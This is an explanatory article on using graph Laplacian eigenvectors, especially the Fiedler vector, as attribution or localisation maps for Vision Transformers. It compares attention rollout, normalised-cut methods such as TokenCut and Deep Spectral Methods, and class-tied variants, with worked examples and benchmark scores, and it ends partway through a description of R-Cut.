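# Graph Laplacian eigenvectors and the Fiedler vector as attribution maps for Transformers

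## Attribution maps, attention maps and the graph Laplacian

A Transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens and repeatedly updates each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of the others. An attribution map gives each token a score intended to measure how much it contributed to a given output. Attribution maps for Transformers usually come from the network's attention weights or from gradients. A graph Laplacian map instead treats the tokens as nodes of a graph, where the edge between each pair is weighted by how similar or how strongly linked the two are. The map is an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, a matrix made from those weights. The most commonly used eigenvector is the Fiedler vector, which divides the graph where the links between its parts are weak. Computer-vision researchers used it in 2022 to find objects in images without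 labels, and by 2026 others had applied the same mathematics to single attention heads and to language models.

### From patches to a class

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted the Transformer from text to images with very few changes. Their Vision Transformer cuts the image into small square patches and treats each one as a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 yields a grid of 14 × 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns them into the patch's first vector. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the sequence. It also adds a CLS (short for "classification") token, which corresponds to no part of the image and brings the total to 197 tokens.

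The tokens pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base model. Each layer has a self-attention step, which mixes the tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token separately. Each step adds its output to its input, which is called a residual connection. After the last layer, a classifier takes only the final CLS vector as input.

That last detail matters for everything below. The patches can affect the class scores only through what reaches the CLS token, and attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. Inside an attention head, three learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The weight of token j in the update of token i is

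Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them sum to one. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. The base model runs twelve such heads side by side in every layer, each with its own A.

### What an attribution map is meant to say

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a vector φ(f, x) that distributes credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among the features of the input x. An attribution is therefore always relative to an output, and a procedure that doesn't use the output needs some other justification for being called an attribution.

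Even for a fixed output, people want different things from the map. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that the literature has not settled whether a good map should cover all the pixels of the recognised object or only the sparse locations that led to the predicted label. The first goal is localisation, or how well the map matches the object that people have marked. The second is faithfulness, or how well it identifies the parts of the input that the output depends on. If a classifier recognises boats mostly by the water around them, a faithful map will mostly highlight the water and so localise the boat poorly.

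Established attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to modelling choices built into each method that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Disagreement with an attention map therefore does not by itself show that a Fiedler vector is wrong.

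### Three maps for comparison

Raw CLS attention is the simplest attention-based map. It takes the CLS token's row of A from the last layer, averages it over the heads (or uses a single head), and arranges the 196 patch weights on the 14 by 14 grid.

Its popularity owes much to *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, a method for training a Vision Transformer without labels. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a running average of earlier students, on different crops of the same image. The resulting CLS attention often traces the outline of objects. To measure this, the researchers kept the patches that held 60% of the attention and compared this mask with the marked objects in the PASCAL VOC 2012 images. The overlap, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 45.9 for DINO, 27.3 for the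 same architecture trained with labels and 22.0 for a network with random weights. So the network trained to classify, whose decisions most people would want explained, scored not much higher than the random one.

The survey *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (2023) notes that different attention heads in DINO pick out different objects and regions, and that the attention gets noisier in complex scenes. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026) attributes the noise to the training objective, which makes the CLS token summarise the whole image, including the background. This is one reason to use the links between patches instead of the CLS token.

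Last-layer attention is also hard to interpret because each patch vector already contains information from many other patches. A large weight on patch 40 need not mean that the content of patch 40 mattered. The standard correction is attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which accounts for the residual connection. If V holds the token vectors, one attention step gives, in simplified form, V + AV = (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving A + I makes each row sum to one again. Rollout averages A over the heads in each layer, forms (A + I)/2, and multiplies these matrices together from the last layer down to the first. The CLS row of the product is the map.

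A network with two layers and two patches, a and b, shows the effect. Suppose that in the first layer, a has weight 0.8 on b and 0.2 on itself, and CLS has weight only on itself. In the second layer, CLS has weight 0.8 on a and 0.2 on itself, so raw attention in that layer gives b zero. Rollout multiplies the halved weights along each path and adds up the paths, which gives 0.24 to a, 0.16 to b and 0.60 to CLS. Patch b gets 0.16 because its content reached CLS through a.

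Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and correlated those changes with the maps over 2,000 sentences. For the final layer, the average correlation was 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout had little advantage on a larger model fine-tuned for sentiment, where the correlation with input gradients, another measure of importance, was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout better describes where attention could have carried information, but it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward steps, so a token can have a high weight even if its value vector makes no difference to the class.

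Neither map depends on the class, so we get the same map whether we ask why the model answered "dog" or why it gave "cat" some probability. Chefer and colleagues designed their method to produce a different map for each class.

1. Choose a class t and give its output a relevance of one and every other class zero.
2. Pass the relevance backwards through the network, layer by layer, with rules that keep its total constant. The residual additions and the matrix products inside attention need a special normalisation, because the plain rules either produce exploding values there or fail to conserve the total.
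3. For every attention matrix, also compute the gradient ∇A, which says how the score of class t would change if each attention weight changed slightly.
4. Multiply gradient and relevance entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add I.
5. Multiply the resulting matrices across the layers and read the CLS row, as in rollout.

The last two steps are rollout with a different matrix in place of A. Both the relevance and the gradient start from class t, so the map is specific to that class. In experiments on images with two objects, the method produced a separate map for each object.

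### The graph Laplacian

A Laplacian map begins with an affinity graph. Its nodes are the patches, and the weight wᵢⱼ of the edge between patches i and j measures how similar their vectors are, or how strong the attention between them is. The standard theory, which *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) sets out from first principles, requires non-negative weights that are the same in both directions. In a Transformer, however, the cosine similarity of two vectors can be negative, and an attention matrix is not symmetric, since the weight of j in the update of i generally differs from the weight of i in the update of j. Every method has to make its weights meet these requirements before the algebra below applies.

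Let W be the matrix of weights. The degree dᵢ of a node is the sum of its weights, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − W.

Now put a number xᵢ on each patch and collect the numbers in a vector x. The quantity xᵀLx measures how much x varies across the edges of the graph. Writing it out gives

xᵀLx = Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ² − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

Because dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, the first term equals Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢ², and by symmetry it also equals Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ². Taking half of each version,

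xᵀLx = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ² − 2xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ²) = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)².

The double sum counts every pair twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i), and the factor ½ corrects for this. So xᵀLx is the sum over edges of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)². A difference between the values at the two ends of an edge increases this sum, and increases it more when the edge has a larger weight.

A constant vector x minimises xᵀLx, giving a value of zero. It satisfies Lx = 0, so the smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. Since a constant vector contains no information about the image, we exclude it by minimising xᵀLx over vectors of fixed length whose entries sum to zero. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the solution is the eigenvector of the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector after the mathematician Miroslav Fiedler. Fiedler (1973), in *Algebraic connectivity of graphs*, studied that eigenvalue as a measure of how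 well connected a graph is.

The Fiedler vector's entries sum to zero but are not all zero, so some are positive and others negative, and the values must change sign somewhere in the graph. Among vectors of the same norm whose entries sum to zero, it minimizes the sum of squared differences across edges, with each difference weighted by its edge weight. Patches joined by heavy edges therefore get nearly equal values, and most of the change falls across light edges. If the graph has two connected components, this sum can be zero. Zero is then an eigenvalue with multiplicity two, and a vector with a different constant value on each component separates them exactly.

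### Five patches by hand

In an example image of five patches, patches 1 and 2 show an object and patches 3 to 5 show the background. Edges within a group have weight 1, and edges between the groups have weight 0.1. Patch 1 then has degree 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, patch 3 has degree 2 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2, and the Laplacian is as follows.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
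| 2 | −1 | 1.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 2.2 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 2.2 |

If x equals a on the object and b on the background, the first row of Lx is 0.3(a − b) and the third is 0.2(b − a). The entries of x must sum to zero, so 2a + 3b = 0, which a = 3 and b = −2 satisfy. The first row is then 1.5 = 0.5 × 3 and the third is −1 = 0.5 × (−2), so (3, 3, −2, −2, −2) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5.

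The remaining eigenvectors separate patches within a group. The vector (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) has eigenvalue 2.3, and (0, 0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, −2) both have eigenvalue 3.2. The constant vector has eigenvalue 0, and the Fiedler vector, which divides object from background, has eigenvalue 0.5. To check the 0.5, note that six edges of weight 0.1 cross the boundary and the Fiedler vector's values differ by 5 across each, so the weighted sum of squared differences is 6 × 0.1 × 25 = 15. Dividing by the squared length of the vector, 30, gives 0.5. The same calculation gives 1.625 for (4, −1, −1, −1, −1), which separates patch 1 from all the others.

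The vector's sign is arbitrary, which causes trouble when it is used as an attribution map. If (3, 3, −2, −2, −2) solves the equation, so does (−3, −3, 2, 2, 2), and which one a program returns depends on numerical details of the computation. In many attribution maps, a negative score means evidence against the class, but here it only means that a node is on the other side of the split.

The smaller group also gets the larger values, because its two entries have to balance the other three. If patches 3 to 5 had been the object, as in a close-up, every number would be the same and the highest values would fall on the background. Taking absolute values removes the ambiguity of sign, but it assumes that the object is the smaller part of the picture. Methods that find objects from patch graphs all need some rule beyond the eigenvector itself for deciding which group is the object.

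The map also contains no class information if W is computed from the similarity of patch vectors, because W alone determines the map and no class score is used to compute it. Raw attention and rollout partly share this limitation, but they at least use the row of the CLS token, which the classifier uses to make its decision. A graph of patches alone does not contain that token.

### Cuts and the normalised cut

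The weight of a cut between two groups of nodes, A and B, is the total weight of the edges between them. In the five-patch image, the cut between object and background has weight 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. Von Luxburg explains that the lightest cut often separates a single node from all the rest, so finding it is not a reliable way to segment an image.

Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, proposed a criterion that takes account of the size of the groups. Let vol(A) be the sum of the degrees of the nodes in A. The normalised cut is

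Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B).

A tiny group has a tiny volume, so cutting it off gives a large normalised cut. In the example the volumes are 2.6 and 6.6, and the normalised cut is 0.6/2.6 + 0.6/6.6, about 0.32. A split is good when a random walk that moves from patch to patch, with probabilities proportional to the edge weights, seldom crosses it. The first fraction is the chance that a walker on the object steps off it in the next move, about 23%. The second is the chance that a walker on the background steps onto the object, about 9%.

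Finding the best normalised cut exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large graphs in general. The way round is a relaxation. One writes the split as a vector y that takes one value on A and another on B, chosen so that yᵀLy divided by yᵀDy equals Ncut(A, B). Then one drops the demand that y take only two values and lets every entry be any real number, provided that the entries, each weighted by its degree, still sum to zero. What remains is an eigenvalue problem,

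(D − W)y = λDy,

and its solution is the y that belongs to the second-smallest λ. The simplest way back to a split is to put the positive entries on one side and the negative ones on the other. For an image of 196 patches all this involves a matrix of 196 by 196, which a computer handles in a moment.

In the five-patch case, the solution is proportional to (33, 33, −13, −13, −13), and λ is again about 0.32. The relaxation doesn't change the answer here, because the graph is so symmetric that the best real-valued vector has only two distinct values anyway.

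The example becomes less regular with a sixth patch that resembles none of the others in particular and connects to each of them with weight 0.1. Isolating this patch cuts edges with a total weight of 0.5, while separating patches 1 and 2 from the rest cuts a total of 0.8, so the lightest cut isolates the sixth patch. The normalised cut favours separating patches 1 and 2, with a value of 0.39 against 1.05 for isolating the sixth patch. The relaxed solution is roughly (1, 1, −0.42, −0.42, −0.42, 0.23). Splitting it by sign groups the sixth patch with the object, for a normalised cut of 0.40, slightly worse than the best. The unnormalised L does worse on this graph because its second-smallest eigenvalue, 0.6, occurs twice, so there is no single Fiedler vector. One eigenvector isolates the sixth patch, another separates the object, and every nonzero linear combination of the two is an equally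 valid solution.

The loss from relaxing the problem was small here, but it can be large. Von Luxburg writes that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" on the quality of the relaxed solution, and gives the example of ladder-shaped graphs with some of the rungs missing. The best cut goes across the ladder and severs two edges. The spectral method cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs, so its result gets worse relative to the best cut as the ladder gets longer. She thinks the method is popular more because the linear algebra is easy than because the solutions are good.

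Von Luxburg warns that authors use "graph Laplacian" for several different matrices. "Fiedler vector" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to the second solution of Lx = λx or of Ly = λDy. These vectors can differ in more than scale. For instance, a patch's similarity to itself cancels out of L but stays in D, so it affects only the second problem.

### How researchers score a map

The basic measure of localisation is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted region and the marked object divided by the total area they cover. The DINO overlaps above are IoU scores, also called Jaccard similarity. Object-discovery work mostly reports CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with a box that people drew around an object.

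The pointing game is a less demanding test, which counts a hit if the map's highest point falls on the object, or in practice often inside the object's box. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) showed that a hit can mean little. On their 1,000 ImageNet images, a randomly chosen point scored about 0.61 because the boxes are large, and attention rollout on a standard Vision Transformer scored 0.64. They prefer an energy-based version, which measures the share of the map's total that lies within the object's exact outline. On this measure, a random map scored 0.18 and none of the gradient and activation-map methods they tried scored above 0.60. The pointing game has a further problem with Fiedler vectors, because the wrong sign moves the highest point to the other side of the cut.

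Perturbation tests are meant to measure how faithful an attribution map is to the model. The positive test masks the most relevant pixels first, so accuracy should fall quickly. The negative test masks the least relevant pixels first, so accuracy should stay high. The score is the average accuracy as masking increases from 10% to 90% of the pixels, so a lower score is better in the positive test and a higher score is better in the negative test. However, an image with half its pixels masked is unlike anything in the training data, which may cause some of the drop in accuracy.

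Chefer and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the three attention-related maps, using a Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet.

| Map | Mean IoU with marked objects (higher is better) | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLS attention | 46.4 | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 55.4 | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 62.0 | 17.0 | 54.2 |

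The methods rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. The relevance method leads rollout by more than six points in overlap with the object, but by only one when the least relevant pixels are removed first. These perturbation scores are for the class that the model predicted. When the researchers used the true class instead, the relevance method's scores improved slightly, to 16.0 and 55.0. They reported no new scores for rollout or raw attention, whose maps do not change with the class.

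## Finding objects with Deep Spectral Methods and TokenCut

Two research groups separately used the Fiedler vector of a patch graph to find objects in photographs. Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) presented their method in *Deep Spectral Methods*, and Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) presented theirs, TokenCut, in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*. Both methods start from a Vision Transformer trained with DINO, without labels, and draw a box around the main object with no further training.

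Both methods compare patches by their key vectors in the last attention layer. CLS attention compares these keys only with the CLS token's query, while a patch graph compares them with one another (*Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, 2024). For 196 patches, the attention map has 196 values and the graph has 19,110, one for each pair of patches.

### From keys to a box in Deep Spectral Methods

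Deep Spectral Methods scales every key vector to length one and stacks them as the rows of a matrix f, so ffᵀ holds the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues set the negative entries to zero, reasoning that the features are meant to group similar patches, not to contrast opposite ones. This also makes the weights non-negative, as the Laplacian requires.

Patches of 16 × 16 pixels give only a coarse outline, so the method adds a second set of affinities based on colour. It shrinks the image to one eighth of its height and width and describes each remaining point by its hue, saturation, brightness and position. Each point has edges only to its nearest neighbours under this description, with a weight of one minus the distance. The method then enlarges the patch affinities to the same grid and adds the two:

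W = W_feat + λW_knn,

where λ sets how much the colour counts. In one test, colour alone put only 24.2% of boxes in the right place. Adding colour to the features of a large model with 8-pixel patches raised its score from 60.5% to 62.7%.

The eigenvectors come from the normalised Laplacian, D^(−1/2)(D − W)D^(−1/2). If y solves the normalised-cut problem (D − W)y = λDy, the matching eigenvector of this matrix is D^(1/2)y. Each entry of y is therefore multiplied by the square root of its node's degree, which doesn't change its sign.

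To draw a box, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues separate the patches with positive entries in the Fiedler vector from those with negative ones, take the smaller region as the object, and enclose its largest connected piece. To get a mask, they refine the coarse region with a conditional random field, which moves the boundary to follow colour edges in the full-size image. The later eigenvectors divide the image further. To label whole scenes, they cluster the patches by their values in the first 15 eigenvectors, which gives 15 segments per image, and then group similar segments across the dataset.

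### From keys to a box in TokenCut

TokenCut uses no colour, and its edges are all or nothing.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the keys of every pair of patches.
2. Give the edge a weight of 1 if the similarity is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. The tiny weight keeps the graph connected.
3. Solve (D − W)y = λDy and take the y with the second-smallest λ.
4. Split the patches at the mean of y.
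5. Find the patch with the largest absolute value. Its side of the split is the foreground.
6. Keep the connected region of the foreground that contains this patch, and draw a box around it.

Processing an image of 480 × 480 pixels takes about a third of a second. Step 2 discards most of the detail in the similarities, but this barely affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues kept the actual similarity wherever it exceeded the threshold, the share of correct boxes on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 68.8% to 68.9%.

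An extended version of the work, *TokenCut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), compares ways to split y in step 4. Splitting at the mean gave 68.8% on VOC 2007 and 72.1% on VOC 2012. Splitting where the two groups have the lowest normalised cut gave 67.3% and 69.7%, so a better cut by the method's own criterion produced slightly worse boxes. On images from the COCO dataset, k-means clustering of the values did better than the mean, with 61.6% against 58.8%.

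Step 5 assumes that the object has fewer links in total, and so a smaller volume, than the background. The entries of y, weighted by degree, sum to zero, so in a clean split the side with the smaller volume gets the larger absolute value. Deep Spectral Methods instead picks the side with fewer patches, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose an object covers 120 of 196 patches but varies so much that each of its patches links to only 40 patches (itself included), while the 76 background patches all link to one another. The object then has a volume of about 4,800 and the background about 5,776, so TokenCut picks the object and Deep Spectral Methods picks the background. If all 120 object patches were alike, the object's volume would be 14,400 and both methods would pick the background.

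### Comparison with CLS attention

Both papers take their attention baseline from *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021). For each head in the last layer of a small DINO model, that paper kept the 60% of patches with the most attention and drew a box around the largest connected group of them. It reported the score of the head that did best over the whole dataset.

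Siméoni and colleagues introduced LOST, which uses a patch graph but no eigenvector. LOST links two patches if the dot product of their keys is not negative, and takes the patch with the fewest links as a seed. It then adds patches that have few links and resemble the seed, and draws a box around the connected region that is similar to this set.

The table gives CorLoc for 5,011 images from VOC 2007, 11,540 from VOC 2012 and 19,817 from COCO.

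| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS attention, best head | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Deep Spectral Methods | 62.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

The COCO figure for Deep Spectral Methods comes from its own paper. Wang and colleagues list it as 56.2, which makes TokenCut's lead look four points smaller.

The eigenvector maps beat the attention map by 10 to 26 points. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of map on localisation, because all four methods use DINO features, but it does not isolate the effect of the eigenvector. LOST uses no eigenvector but still gains 16 to 18 points over attention on the VOC images and nearly 9 on COCO, between half and 70% of TokenCut's lead. Most of the improvement on VOC therefore comes from comparing patches with one another instead of with the CLS token. TokenCut scores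 7 to 8 points higher than LOST, and Deep Spectral Methods scores 1 to 2.5 points higher.

The baseline is also at a disadvantage because of how it turns attention into a box. It keeps 60% of the patches, and if these form a single piece, the box covers at least 60% of the image. Such a box can reach an IoU of 0.5 only with an object whose own box covers more than 30% of the image. A smaller object can count only if the kept patches form separate pieces. Caron and colleagues had instead kept the patches that held 60% of the attention, and their number varies by image. TokenCut's split also adapts to the image, so some of its lead may come from better thresholding rather than a better map. None of these papers applies the same splitting rule to both the attention map and the eigenvector.

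Using the marked boxes to pick the best attention head favours the baseline. TokenCut's threshold of 0.2 also gives the best scores on these same benchmarks, but the choice makes little difference, since any value from 0 to 0.3 scores within three points of the best. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues mostly used a larger DINO model than the attention baseline did. With the small model and no colour information, their method scored 61.6 on VOC 2007, still far above attention but slightly below LOST.

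The comparison also omits attention rollout and the class-specific maps of Chefer and colleagues, both of which overlapped with marked objects better than raw attention did in a supervised classifier. CorLoc scores only a box, so it doesn't test whether the values inside the box, which an attribution map would present as degrees of importance, mean anything.

### Why the main object, and when something else

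The Fiedler vector usually picks out an object because of how people take photographs and how DINO represents them, although its mathematical definition doesn't refer to objects. A typical photograph shows one object in front of a background whose patches resemble one another. Siméoni and colleagues observed that the DINO keys of patches within an object correlate positively with each other and negatively with those of the background. Most of the heavy edges therefore lie within the two regions, and the minimum normalised cut follows the object's outline. Because the normalised cut penalises groups with a small volume, it tends to separate a large region that differs from its surroundings rather than an isolated detail. Smaller or less distinct regions appear in the later eigenvectors, which have larger eigenvalues.

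The same reasoning predicts the failures. Old photographs and web images sometimes have a uniform frame that looks unlike the picture inside it. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues found that the Fiedler vector nearly always picks out this frame. In other failures, it isolated a very small foreground object instead of what a person would call the main one.

Objects of the same kind tend to fall on the same side of the split because their keys are similar. The typical localisation error of Deep Spectral Methods is a box around a group of people instead of a single person. TokenCut keeps only one connected region, so it can separate people who stand apart but not people who overlap. If an image contains objects of different kinds, such as a person and a dog, the vector may separate either one from everything else or both from the background. If two of these cuts have nearly the same value, a slightly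 different image can produce the other cut.

Choosing the smaller region as the object fails when the object is larger than the background. Siméoni and colleagues list this as a weakness of LOST, because its seed then tends to fall on the background. Wang and colleagues show examples in which Deep Spectral Methods swaps foreground and background on a large object while TokenCut draws the correct box. TokenCut's rule can help when a large object is varied, as in the 120-patch example, but not when it is uniform.

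The normalised cut can split an object whose parts are unlike each other. For example, an image of 100 patches might show a white dog with a dark head on snow, with 10 patches of head, 20 of body and 70 of snow. Patches of the same kind might have a similarity of 1, body and snow patches 0.5, and head patches only 0.1 to either. Separating the whole dog from the snow then gives a normalised cut of 0.72, while separating the head from everything else gives a lower value, 0.49. The Fiedler vector has a large value on the head and small values of the opposite sign on the body and snow, so splitting it at zero or at the mean finds only the head.

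DINO's features do sometimes group parts in this way. When Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues clustered segments across VOC 2012, one cluster appeared to contain the heads of various animal species. Occlusion causes a related error in TokenCut. If a post stands in front of a cow, it splits the cow into two regions of the grid, and the method boxes only the region that contains the largest value.

### No class score goes in

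Both methods build W from patch keys alone, and no step uses a class score or any other output of the network. Their maps therefore describe how the last layer represents the patches rather than a decision, and in these experiments DINO had not learned any classes to decide between.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that locating an object and recognising it are largely separate. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen DINO network and ran TokenCut on the keys from the same network, so training the classifier could not change the boxes. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the classifier named the right species in 79.5% of images and TokenCut drew a correct box in 91.8%. Both were right in 72.9%, almost exactly the 73.0% expected if the two were statistically independent, so a correct box did not make a correct label more likely. On ImageNet the classifier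 was right in 77.0% of images, the box in 65.4% and both in 52.3%. This is slightly more than the 50.4% expected under independence, possibly because some images are easy for both.

TokenCut fails on networks trained to classify, which are the ones people usually want to explain. Wang and colleagues applied it to DeiT, a Vision Transformer of the same size trained with ImageNet labels, and CorLoc fell to 2.4 on VOC 2007, 2.9 on VOC 2012 and 3.5 on COCO. Selective Search, an older method for proposing boxes that does not use DINO features, scores 18.8, 20.9 and 16.0 on the same datasets. The cause is unclear, but TokenCut does work with networks other than DINO. On VOC 2007 it scored 66.2 with MoCo v3 and 61.5 with MAE, both also trained without labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method does not suit supervised Transformers. The CorLoc scores in the table therefore give no reason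 to expect that a Fiedler vector will localise objects in an ordinary image classifier, let alone show what the classifier used.

### Steering the cut with labelled patches

When an image contains several objects, the normalised cut cannot take into account which one the user wants. *PANC* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) adds labelled patches from other images to the graph. Someone first outlines the target, such as a dog, in a few example images. Patches that lie at least 60% inside an outline become foreground examples, and those at most 5% inside become background examples. These join the new image's patches in a single graph with weights exp(similarity/0.7), which are always positive and need no threshold.

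The graph also gets two extra nodes, called anchors. Every foreground example has an edge to the foreground anchor and every background example has an edge to the background anchor. The patches of the new image have no edges to either. If y₊ is the value at the foreground anchor and αᵢ the weight of the edge from example i, the foreground edges add

Σᵢ αᵢ(yᵢ − y₊)²

to the weighted sum of squared differences in the normalised-cut problem, and the background edges add a matching term. Examples with the same label therefore tend to get similar values. Patches in the new image that resemble them tend to get similar values too, because they share heavy edges with them. The examples also replace the rules of thumb for choosing the object's side. Gutiérrez and colleagues flip the sign of the vector if the foreground examples have the lower median, and then choose the threshold that best separates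 the two sets of examples.

The steering test used eight COCO images that contain both people and dogs, and measured the IoU between the mask and the intended class.

| Examples added to the graph | Person | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 48.8 |
| Of the other class | 29.0 | 32.1 |
| Of the wanted class | 60.6 | 56.8 |

The test has only eight images, but the scores in both columns change as expected, including a drop when the examples show the wrong class.

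On larger datasets, the benefit depends on how clearly the object stands out. On DUTS, a set of everyday scenes with one prominent object, TokenCut reached an IoU of 62.1 with features from DINOv3, a successor to DINO, and PANC reached 66.5. On CrackForest, a set of photographs of thin cracks in road surfaces, TokenCut scored 46.2 and PANC scored 91.0. PANC's labelled patches account for much of its advantage. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier with the same labelled patches and no graph cut scored 79.1 on CrackForest. On DUTS, a method that spreads the labels along a similarity graph came within two points of PANC.

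The CrackForest results also reverse the ranking of the two original methods. With features from the first DINO and no labels, Deep Spectral Methods scored 82.3 and TokenCut 30.1. The colour term might explain this, since a crack is usually darker than the road around it, but Gutiérrez and colleagues did not test that.

PANC's map changes with the target because a person outlines examples of each target class, and the method never uses a class score from the network. The map for "dog" marks patches that group with the labelled dog patches, whether or not a classifier would predict "dog". Tying an eigenvector to a model's own prediction requires another signal, such as a gradient.

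### Using the cut inside a classifier

*microCLIP* (Ali, Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses the cut as one step in a classifier. It adapts CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, to tasks such as telling apart car models or aircraft types, and does so without labels. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its CLS vector with vectors for written descriptions of the classes. Ali and colleagues argue that the CLS vector misses the small local details these tasks depend on.

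Their method applies a normalised cut to CLIP's patch vectors and, following TokenCut, selects the side containing the patch with the largest absolute value in the eigenvector. It averages the selected patches and uses the average as the query in an extra attention step over all the patches. This produces a second summary vector alongside the CLS vector. The model scores the classes with each vector and averages the scores.

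Across 13 datasets, microCLIP reached an average accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 65.8% for the best earlier method of the same type. The cut contributed only a small part of this. On the six datasets that the researchers used to test individual components, accuracy was 64.3% with the cut and 1.4 points lower when they built the query from randomly selected patches. Using the average of the selected patches as the second vector, without the attention step, gave 60.7%. A plain average of all the patches gave 62.3%, so discarding the rest of the image lowered accuracy. Ali and colleagues report that local selection works poorly on some datasets, such as textures and close-ups of flowers, where the category fills the frame and leaves no background to cut away.

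In microCLIP, unlike in TokenCut, the cut affects the prediction because it shapes the query. But the selected region is not an attribution map for the predicted class. microCLIP makes the cut before it computes any class score, and the attention step that follows uses every patch, so a patch outside the region can contribute more to the prediction than one inside it.

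## Tying the eigenvectors to a prediction with R-Cut and DSMI

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog". Swapping the "dog" and "cat" rows of its final linear layer changes the label to "cat" but leaves the patch vectors, edge weights and Fiedler vector unchanged, so the same map would have to explain both labels. Filling the whole classifier head, which turns the final CLS vector into class scores, with random numbers doesn't change the map either. Raw attention and rollout share this defect, but the class-specific maps of Chefer and colleagues do not.

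A Laplacian map can depend on the prediction only if some step uses the network's output. R-Cut uses the output to reweight the patch vectors before it builds the graph. DSMI builds its graph without the output, then multiplies the eigenvector by gradients.

### How R-Cut builds its graph

Niu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *R-Cut*, proposed a method for Vision Transformers trained to classify. The journal version (2024) has the same scores and adds a discussion of the method's limits. The steps below are for the base model, which has 196 patches.

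1. Take the patch vectors from the normalisation step that follows the last layer's attention, and leave out the CLS token. Each vector has 768 dimensions.
2. For each dimension, arrange its 196 values on the 14 by 14 grid, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
3. Multiply the image by this grid, which darkens it wherever the dimension has a low value.
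4. Run the darkened image through the classifier. The weight wₖ of dimension k is the cosine similarity between the class probabilities for the darkened image and those for the original.
5. Multiply dimension k by wₖ in every patch vector.
6. Link two patches with an edge of weight 1 if the cosine similarity of their reweighted vectors is at least 0.05, and with weight 0 otherwise.
7. Solve the normalised-cut problem for this graph and take the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue.
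8. Keep the values at or above the mean, set the rest to zero, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

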